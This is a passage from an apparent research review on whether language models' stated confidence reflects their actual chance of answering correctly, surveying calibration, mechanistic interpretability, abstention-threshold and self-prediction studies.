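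Averaging stated confidence and sample agreement with only two samples beat either signal alone with eight. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as both signals contributed. Other methods combine different signals. For example, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes CoCoA, which multiplies a confidence score for the greedy answer by a measure of how much that answer differs from the samples.

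A gain from combining the two signals shows that each contains some information the other lacks, but it does not prove that they measure different things. Two inaccurate thermometers, for example, can give a better reading together than either gives alone. Agreement was also a very coarse measure in this test, because two samples can produce an agreement rate of only 0.5 or 1, so almost any related signal would have improved it.

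More samples help to distinguish the two explanations. If stated confidence were only a noisy report of the agreement rate, it would add nothing once there were enough samples to measure agreement precisely. With eight samples, adding stated confidence still raised the AUROC of agreement by 0.090 in mathematics, 0.065 in other sciences and 0.057 in the humanities. This suggests that stated confidence carries information beyond agreement, but it isn't conclusive because eight samples still leave considerable noise. Del and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between the two signals rose with the number of samples, which suggests that noise had been lowering the measured correlation. The correlation was lowest in mathematics, where combining the signals helped most.

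The errors that Tan and colleagues studied are a clearer case because the sampled answers were unanimous but wrong, so agreement gives almost no information about them. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on these errors. Asking a model about its answer can therefore give some evidence of error that repeated sampling misses. Conversely, sampling can show that other attempts reach a different answer, which the model's assessment of a single response may not reflect.

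Combining agreement with other confidence signals doesn't always help. In Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions, agreement alone had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the correctness of the majority answer, compared with 0.30 when it was combined with stated confidence and P(True). Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence signals such as token probability, and none reliably chose better answers than a plain majority vote. The weighted votes picked the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. A combined signal may identify doubtful answers better without helping to choose better replacements.

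How decisively a model words an answer is also only loosely related to agreement among its sampled answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a score for how well the two match. A score of 0.5 means no relation, and the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

These results make it unlikely that stated confidence simply reflects the agreement rate. They do not show whether stated confidence estimates the success rate, because Del and colleagues tested both signals against the correctness of the majority answer. They also measured only AUROC, because they did not trust either scale as a probability. If the two signals average 0.8, that therefore does not mean that 80% of rollouts would be correct.

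## What the stated number responds to

A model's stated confidence can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones without being an estimate of correctness. For example, a model that states higher confidence when a question contains a familiar name would show this pattern if those questions were easier. Reading 80% as a success rate assumes that the number depends on the chance of being correct and little else. Researchers have tested this assumption by changing a model's internal activity, the answer it has to judge, and the scoring rule in its instructions. Most of the models they used had ordinary chat training but were not specifically trained to state their confidence.

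### When the model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it or has already done so before the request. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which answered 77.4% of their TriviaQA questions correctly. In a second prompt, they showed the model the question and its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The labels had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they gave some information about whether the answers were correct.

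For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers (62 in Gemma). Through a mechanism called attention, the computation at one token can use the activations of earlier tokens but not of later ones. The line break after the answer comes before the request for confidence, so its activations cannot depend on that request. The model produces its label at the colon that ends the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues intervened at both places:

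- Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations. The pattern here was the difference between average activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding it at the line break raised the model's confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25, compared with layers 30 to 35 at the colon.
- Patching repairs one part of a damaged computation. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25. Restoring the next token recovered none.
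- Swapping moves activations from one question to another. When the line break of a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had a much smaller effect.
- Attention blocking stops one token from using another's activations. Blocking the colon from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. Blocking it from the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came at earlier layers.

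Together, these results are good evidence that Gemma forms its confidence just after the answer and retrieves it later. The information probably reaches the stated number by other routes too. With a longer prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to information passing through the hundred or so tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping also worked at the line break. But replacing the activations there with an average had no effect, probably because the end of the written reasoning carried the same information.

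Token probabilities explained only a small part of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. When Gemma gave its answer and confidence in the same response, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained 4.9% of the variance. When Gemma gave its confidence in reply to the second prompt, the average explained 8.4%, and adding five other summaries of the token probabilities raised this to 10.0%. Activations at the line break explained another 38%. Some of the remaining variance is inconsistency, since the confidence Gemma gave in the first response explained only 40% of the variance in the confidence it gave in the second.

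Kumaran and colleagues infer that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. They also found that intervening on the token just before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first word, did not affect confidence. Activations there predicted about 20% of the variance in confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. Gemma is therefore unlikely to compute a success rate before it answers and repeat it later, although it could still estimate one afterwards.

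However, showing that stated confidence reflects more than token probability does not establish that it reflects an evaluation of the answer. The 38% measures how well the activations predict the stated number, not whether that number is a judgement of correctness. A general readiness to stand by certain answers could produce the same result. Token probability was also slightly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

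### Correctness or willingness to commit

Dharshan Kumaran, the first author of that study, tested the alternative in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first phase of the experiment, the model answers a question and states its confidence, without being told that a second phase will follow. In the second, it sees its answer again and either commits to it, which shows the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which shows the user "I don't know".

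Kumaran then asks which of two things the confidence predicts better: whether the answer was correct, or whether the model later committed to it. The decision-truth gap is the difference between the two AUROCs:

gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness

The first AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model commits to has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it withholds. Four models without written reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) each answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving eight combinations of model and question set. The gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 with the ten labels and from −0.05 to +0.25 with numbers from 0 to 100. With the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to be calibrated, the gap was near zero or negative in seven of the eight.

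A regression on all three signals supported the same conclusion. For predicting whether an answer was correct, the option probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the signals explained together, and stated confidence typically added about 2%. For predicting whether the model committed to an answer or abstained, the better of the two forms of stated confidence typically added 34%.

A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. A model might honestly report a noisy estimate of whether it is right and abstain whenever that estimate is low. In the earlier example, the 100 rollouts had perfectly calibrated confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If the model abstained below 0.5, it would withhold exactly the 30 answers marked 0.1, so its confidence would predict the decision with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness would be 0.875, because some answers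 marked 0.9 are wrong and some marked 0.1 are right. The gap would be +0.125, close to the median of +0.13 that Kumaran measured with the ten labels.

Kumaran tries to solve this problem by regressing stated confidence on the option probability, a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer, and analysing only the part of stated confidence that the regression doesn't explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, this remainder is noise and should predict neither the decision nor correctness. If stated confidence also contains a separate readiness to commit, the remainder should predict the decision but not correctness.

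The results fit the second account. With the ten labels, the remainder of stated confidence after removing the option probability predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. The reverse analysis removed stated confidence from the option probability, and that remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

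The test is weaker than it looks, though, because it assumes that noise would predict neither correctness nor the later decision to abstain, which holds only if the noise does not affect that decision. Suppose stated confidence is the sum of a true signal and an error of equal variance, both normally distributed, and the model abstains on the half of its answers with the lowest confidence. Removing the true signal leaves only the error, which has an AUROC of 0.50 for correctness but 0.83 for the decision, because it helped determine which answers the model withheld. The measured pattern could therefore come from a model that sincerely estimates correctness and makes the same mistake in both phases.

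In several combinations, the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have more of this leftover confidence than right ones. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the remainder is not additional information about correctness. That is reasonable, but a persistent misjudgement of correctness would not be additional information either. Kumaran also accepts that an inaccurate subjective estimate of being correct can still count as confidence, and argues only that the stated number is tied more closely to behaviour than to correctness.

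The models' internal activity shows a similar difference. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had read anything about abstaining. The classifiers predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of up to 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.66. At the end of the question, before any answer, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. The activations also fell into two fairly distinct clusters. The smaller one held 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% in which the model later abstained. Adding the part of the confidence pattern unrelated to option probability changed how often Gemma 4 abstained, so this part influences the decision.

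This is strong evidence that the model has mostly decided whether to stand by an answer as soon as it has written it. It doesn't show whether the model stands by the answer because it believes the answer is correct. A classifier will usually predict a model's own decisions better than it predicts facts the model may not know.

Four reasoning models gave much the same result on four question sets. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 pairs of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. Their stated confidence was more useful by comparison. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than option probability did in four of the seven pairs where both were available.

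In the models without reasoning, the ten confidence labels separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, so the stated number is a poor guide to how often the model is right. For reading the number as a probability of being correct, this weak link matters more than whether the rest of the number reflects commitment or sincere error.

### Different answers to the same question

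The evidence so far compares answers to different questions. Another test is to keep the question and change the answer. An answer-level probability should then usually change, while a success rate should stay the same.

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a model that answers a question with "Answer A" at 100% confidence and, when sampled again, with "Answer B" at 95%. It notes that scientists have no consensus on what such numbers represent. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) call the underlying problem answer-independence, a failure to condition confidence on the model's own answer, and identify it as a primary cause of overconfidence. When they compared the confidence models expressed in correct and incorrect answers, the two distributions were usually almost identical, though they differed a good deal in a minority of cases.

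*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites this result, but its experiments suggest a different kind of insensitivity. The researchers had two models with 3 billion weights answer factual questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the true one and changed nothing else. To measure how much the model favored high numbers, such as 90, over low ones, such as 10, they took the difference between the average scores it gave the two groups before choosing a token.

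They then selected cases where the true answer sharply lowered confidence, and looked for the parts of the model responsible. They divided Qwen2.5-3B into 527,743 connections between components. Keeping only the 3,000 most important preserved over 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Eight of the ten most important components for one set of factual questions were also among the top ten for two other sets. Weakening these components lowered the model's ECE on the first set from 0.492 to 0.111.

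The improvement is good evidence that these components raise the stated number. It is weaker evidence that the model can otherwise distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because lowering every number would also improve the ECE of a very overconfident model.

A further test shows what the components respond to. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement and measured the average change in the preference for high numbers over many questions:

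| Replacement | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The true answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said and not in what is true. This fairly describes these cases, since the number hardly depended on whether the replacement was correct. But it differs from answer-independence, because the number depended heavily on which answer was in the conversation.

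Someone who sincerely but wrongly believed that Feilden was an architect would also have little confidence in "politician", "priest" or "board game", so the experiment cannot distinguish indifference to the truth from an honest mistake. Zhao and colleagues also selected these cases because the true answer lowered confidence, so the first row of the table was bound to be negative. In other cases the true answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different.

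A model can evidently use its answer a great deal when it states its confidence and still fail to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, so answer-independence does not show that the model ignores its answer. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, preventing all later tokens from using the answer changed about 70% of Gemma's ratings, and preventing all of them except the line break from using it changed 40%.

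Wang and Stengel-Eskin offer another explanation, suggestibility, which is an uncertain model's tendency to accept a claim simply because it appears in the prompt. In their illustration, a model gives 90% as its confidence that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and 90% again for 1990. Suggestibility could explain why models often give high confidence to several rival answers. It does not fit the cases Zhao and colleagues selected, where the replacement answers were also in the prompt but confidence fell sharply.

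### Answers presented as the model's own

A model's confidence in an answer is also affected by who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open chat models this way on each of the four options for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

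The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The average difference was 27 points on a scale of 0 to 100 when the model chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points for P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer true. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the stated percentage differed by 11 points. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without answer options, so it does not depend on the multiple-choice format.

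Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect and make a model more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own process, because it would have given a different answer if it had not been confident in this one.

That reasoning is partly sound, because the six models answered 58% to 83% of the questions correctly (73% on average), whereas an option picked at random is right 25% of the time. A model therefore has some reason for confidence in an answer it knows is its own. In this experiment, however, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so at least three were not the model's choice. The model's confidence rose because of where the answer appeared, although it could have judged each option on its merits. The wording also differed slightly, as the model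 was asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

The four confidences for a question should add up to 100%, but the average total was 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's.

The success-rate reading could explain much of the first result. If each model had written its accuracy of about 73% beside every option, the total would have been about 290%. The reading cannot explain the second result, because a model's success rate does not measure how likely someone else's answer is to be right. Totals well above 100% for users' answers suggest a more general tendency to give high numbers.

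### A success rate or a habit

If a model's stated confidence does not depend on which answer it gives, the number could reflect its success rate on the question or a habit of stating high numbers. To tell which, researchers need to compare confidence with measured success rates across questions, as well as comparing different answers to the same question. If a model answers one question correctly in 90% of its attempts and another in 20%, it should state very different numbers if it is reporting its success rates, but roughly the same number for both if it is answering out of habit.

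Models often seem to state high confidence out of habit. In Kumaran's experiments, Gemma 4 wrote "100" on more than 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, although all four models without reasoning answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which chat models with 3 billion to 9 billion weights reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. These numbers barely change from one question to the next, so they can't be estimates of success on each question.

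Models seem to overstate their confidence most when they have to give a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when answering in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it rated its confidence with a number. It tended to choose 5, the rating for "certain", in every situation. Gemma 4 showed a similar difference on MMLU-Pro. Its numbers were almost constant, but its choices among the ten labels still helped predict whether it would commit. A model can therefore have information about its uncertainty even when its stated number barely changes.

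For some models, the stated number reflects more than habit. Gemma 3's ten labels had an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA, whereas a constant label would have scored 0.5. But a model could reach 0.71 largely by recognising hard questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that ratings barely separated right from wrong responses to the same question, which suggests that recognising hard questions contributes a good deal.

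The drop in confidence that Zhao and colleagues produced is evidence against reading stated confidence purely as a success rate. Replacing "architect" with "priest" in the conversation does not change the model's success rate on the question about Feilden, so a model reporting that rate should have given the same number. Most likely, stated confidence combines some sensitivity to the question and the answer with a strong tendency towards high numbers. The mixture differs between models and prompts, and these experiments do not show that the part that depends on the question equals the success rate.

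### Following a stated scoring rule

If a model has a usable probability of being correct, it should be able to decide whether to answer when told how answers are scored. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with a rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t points, a value given in the prompt. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so the model should answer only if p is greater than t. A model that is 70% sure should answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.75.

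The main test used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, taken from different stages of chat training. Raising t should make a model abstain more often, or at least no less often. The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 93% | 91% | 92% |

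Adding one line to the prompt raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while changing the threshold t made almost no difference. With the rule alone, raising t even made the models abstain slightly less. On up to 40% of questions for one version, the model abstained at one threshold and answered at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed probability.

With the extra line, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so their abstention rate had little room to rise. But several other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with that line, and their rates also changed by at most 3.4 points. Moon also notes that a stated threshold might itself change a model's beliefs, and the experiment could not rule this out.

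The models might have hardly responded to the threshold because they had no access to their probability of being correct, so Moon supplied it. The prompt showed the model's own answer, stated that it was correct with a probability of, say, 70%, and repeated the scoring rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31, but both still hardly responded to the threshold when the prompt didn't supply a probability.

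Most of these models broke the scoring rule even when they were given the probability, so breaking it is poor evidence about stated confidence in particular. Comparing a model's stated confidence with its decisions is more direct. On average, the models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Their stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum, so it could not guide many decisions.

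This seems to conflict with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer. However, Kumaran tested different models, most of them much larger, and the tests measured different things. A model's stated confidence can be higher for answers it would give than for those it would withhold, even if the model does not compare that number with a threshold. The two clusters in Gemma 4's activations suggest how this could happen. If a model's choice to stand by an answer or not is mostly fixed once it has written the answer, changing t will have little effect.

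Larger models respond more to thresholds, but still imperfectly. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored better by always abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had also found that large models abstained more at higher thresholds. According to Moon, however, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%. The questions had four answer options, so a pure guess would be right 25% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would never have had a reason to abstain at that threshold.

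The models in Moon's study did have some usable information about their chances of answering correctly. Moon used graded answers to convert P(True) into a calibrated probability, then applied the threshold outside the model. The share of questions answered fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This procedure scored 0.067 points per question more than the prompt with the extra line at 0.5, but there was little or no difference at the higher thresholds. It also depended on having graded answers to similar questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, it scored worse at 0.75 than always abstaining.

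Training a model to follow the rule helped only partly. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which was not used in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. After training on four thresholds, the model mostly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

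## Whether models can predict their own success rate

Reading "80%" as a success rate means treating it as a prediction of the model's own behaviour. Researchers can score that prediction by asking the model for a probability, having it attempt the question in a separate conversation, and comparing the probability with the grades.

### Training a model to predict its success

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict their own success rates. They defined P(IK), short for "I know", as the probability that a model will answer a question correctly when it samples at a temperature of 1. Unlike P(True), P(IK) does not refer to any particular answer. An added output layer computes it from the model's activations at the last token of the question, so the model does not write it as text. The training labels came from graded samples.

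P(IK) worked well on new questions of the kind used in training. When trained only on TriviaQA, it also helped to separate the questions a model could answer from those it could not in arithmetic, programming and story completion, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

Although the training used only bare questions, P(IK) rose when the prompt included a text with relevant information or a correct hint for a mathematics problem. A predicted probability of success should rise in these cases, because the additions make a correct answer more likely. P(IK) also responded appropriately to misleading hints.

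This is good evidence that a model's activations contain information about its success before it answers, but it does not establish that a chat model can accurately state its probability of answering correctly when asked.

### Asking before the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. In the prompt, they told the model not to solve the task, warned that failing after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake", and asked for the probability, as a percentage, that a single attempt would succeed. In a separate conversation, each model attempted every task once.

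Every model overestimated its average success rate, despite the warning. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. In the Claude family, the overestimate shrank steadily from the least to the most capable model, and the AUROC seemed to improve too. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either. The Claude AUROCs started low, however, and most were below those of several Llama and GPT models. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the results do not show whether the Claude trend has continued.

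Making only one attempt per task limits how high the AUROC can be, because a model will sometimes fail a task on which its success rate is 60%. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, even using the exact success rates as predictions gave an AUROC of only 0.83.

Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for these tasks. Otherwise, a model could have solved the whole task in its hidden reasoning before it wrote a number, and the number would have been its confidence in a finished solution. The results therefore describe these models without reasoning, which is not how people usually run them on hard programming tasks. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) uses an instruction instead. Its prompt for mathematics problems includes the line "If you start solving the problem, you are failing the task." An instruction is easier to apply,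 but a model may not follow it.

With longer tasks, a model can't work out the full solution before predicting whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs that required many steps, such as running commands and editing files, and asked for a new prediction after each step. The four models run with reasoning on predicted no better than the other six.

The martingale property applies here too, so calibrated predictions should stay the same on average as the tasks progress. All the models' initial predictions were too high, so their averages should have fallen. Only GPT-4o's average fell substantially, while the Claude Sonnet models' averages rose. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but also slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail.

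Failing at earlier tasks only partly improved the models' predictions. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and left its earlier results in the conversation. After eight contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, but its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. It could also mean that the model stated a higher probability than the one that guided its decisions.

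Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, had each model rank groups of four MMLU questions from easiest to hardest for itself, rather than state a probability. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better than similar models without reasoning (68.3% against 68.7%).

However, these scores are weak evidence about success rates. In each pair, the question the model answered correctly counted as easier, and if both answers had the same grade, the question with the shorter response did. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so in roughly four pairs out of five both answers would have had the same grade and the ranking would have depended only on response length.

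### Predicting accuracy when the answer is known

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes a task called self-accuracy, in which a model predicts what share of its responses will be correct. The questions cover school mathematics, programming, social bias and potentially harmful requests. Unlike the prompts above, the prompt for this task normally gives the model the correct answer, or the test cases for a program.

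In one question, a straight man tries on clothes in a store for a long time while a gay man stands and watches. The question is who was uninterested in fashion, and the reference answer is the gay man. Claude Opus 4.7 chose "Not enough information" in all five samples, so its measured success rate was 0. When shown the reference answer, it wrote that it might be biased towards "Not enough information", but it still estimated its chance of matching the reference at 0.6.

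A model that has not been shown the correct answer has to estimate both what it will write and whether that will be right. If it is shown the answer, it only has to estimate how often it would write that answer. This makes self-accuracy a purer test of self-prediction, but less representative of ordinary stated confidence, because people usually ask for confidence when they do not have the answer.

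In a comparison of six frontier models, showing the models the answer only slightly improved their predictions of their own success rates. The score for each question is 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted and measured rates. It averaged 0.789 with the answer shown and 0.759 with it hidden. Neither average is high, since a model that always predicted 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5 and so would score at least 0.75.

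Zeng and colleagues therefore also report skill, which is the model's score minus that of a dummy predictor. For self-accuracy, the dummy always states the model's average measured success rate, whatever the question. If all the model's replies are readable, this gives

skill = (dummy's mean squared error) − (model's mean squared error)

In the earlier example of five easy and five hard questions, the dummy would state 0.6 every time and have an error of 0.24. The model that varied its confidence with the question had an error of 0.21, so its skill is 0.03. A model that predicted every grade perfectly would have a skill of 0.24. The general scale runs from −1 to 1, but skill at self-accuracy can't exceed 0.25 because the dummy's error never exceeds 0.25.

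The table shows self-accuracy skill for three open models. Zeng and colleagues trained each one with reinforcement learning, either on self-accuracy alone or on a mixture of tasks about the model's own behaviour.

| Model | Before training | After self-accuracy training | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.048 | −0.015 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.028 | −0.006 | −0.003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.012 | −0.029 | −0.044 |

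All the values are close to zero, so these models predicted their accuracy about as well as the dummy predictor did. Training helped Llama a little and made GPT-OSS worse. Llama's gain may not come from better predictions, because an unreadable reply counted as the largest possible error. Across the whole set of tasks, more than half of its improvement after mixed training came from producing more readable replies.

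Predictions with a skill of zero can still contain information. The dummy has an advantage because it uses the model's true average, which only someone with graded answers can know. In the ten-question example, the success rates were 0.8 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones. A model that stated 1.0 and 0.6 would separate the two kinds perfectly but have a skill of exactly zero, because every prediction would be 0.2 too high. Overconfidence could likewise have hidden some ability in the three models to predict which questions they would get right.

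The measured success rates were also coarse. The self-accuracy task allows repeated samples, but by default it used one response per question, nominally at temperature 0. Most predictions were therefore scored against a single grade of 0 or 1, which makes the scores noisier.

Models can be very wrong about how added information will affect their answers. Zeng and colleagues used a problem about two people's weights whose answer is 623 pounds, and added a note that one person's "recorded weight" was a pound less than the problem implied. GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When asked whether the note would change their answers, both models predicted it would not, because they would rely on the stated relationship. If 623 is the correct answer, the note had reduced their success rates to 10% and 0%.

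### Whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself

A model could predict its success fairly well just by recognising questions that are hard for most language models. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern about P(IK) and tested it with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Training a model to predict its success also worked slightly better with its own record of right and wrong answers than with the other model's.

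In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues made the stronger claim that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. Their test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. If the model predicts itself better, it may have access to information that an outside observer lacks.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the models needed extra training before they showed strong signs of introspection. It also suggests that differences in what models learned from and how they learn, rather than introspection, could explain why a model sometimes predicts itself better than it predicts others. For example, a model that saw little text about opera may find opera questions unfamiliar and also get them wrong. Its estimates of difficulty would then match its own record better than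 another model's record, even if it never examined its own state.

Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage. They trained models to predict how often a change to the prompt would change an answer, so this test did not involve accuracy. Qwen3-8B could predict Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama could. With another pair of models, each was better at predicting itself:

| Model making the prediction | Skill at predicting Qwen3-8B | Skill at predicting GPT-OSS-20B |
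|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

General ability can't explain this table, because neither model was the better predictor of both. But it could explain the result for Llama, which was much weaker at such tasks before training. So an advantage may exist but be too small to make up for a large difference in ability.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on graded MMLU responses from both models, so that each learned to predict its own correctness and the other's. When the predictor could see the response, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers.

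Predicting from the question alone is closer to predicting a success rate. In this test, Llama predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted this about Llama with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done just as well. Since neither model beat this baseline, the comparison provides little evidence about whether Llama has special knowledge of itself.

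The results with past records are more convincing. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded responses of eight models, and compared it with eight copies each trained on one model's responses. The combined predictor was better for all eight models, with an average gain of 0.041 in AUROC. Having more records to learn from may account for part of the gain, but much of what it learned must have applied to several models, or records from the other seven would not have helped. The predictor transferred less well to new question sets, where it needed some graded answers to restore its calibration.

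Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether it matters that a model is asked about itself. They asked models to predict how their accuracy would vary by subject, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how well several predictions correlated with the model's own accuracy.

| Prediction | Correlation with measured accuracy |
|---|---|
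| The model about itself, given only a description | 0.06 |
| The model about itself, given the test questions | 0.43 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given the test questions | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, given the test questions | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy | 0.83 |

Asking about the model itself made almost no difference. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched the model's success rate better than its own predictions did, probably in part because averaging reduces noise.

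However, this test had little chance of detecting self-knowledge, because models mostly have lower accuracy on the same subjects, and information about one particular model could add little to a prediction. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to one model.

Models can differ more on individual questions. To build their contracts, Barkan and colleagues identified 271 programming tasks that all the models they had tested solved and 193 that all of them failed. On the other 59% of tasks, some models succeeded and others failed, although some of these differences must be luck, since each model had one attempt. The contracts used only the tasks on which every model had the same result, so a model could have made perfect choices from general knowledge of which tasks are hard.

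Models seem to contain some information about their own particular strengths. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports that the probability a model assigns to its own answers carries such information, but not enough to guide decisions better than other models' results do. When one model learned to describe its weaknesses, another model could infer the same weaknesses from the first model's answers. It remains an open question whether any model can report more about itself than others can infer from its answers.

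### What the frequency reading needs

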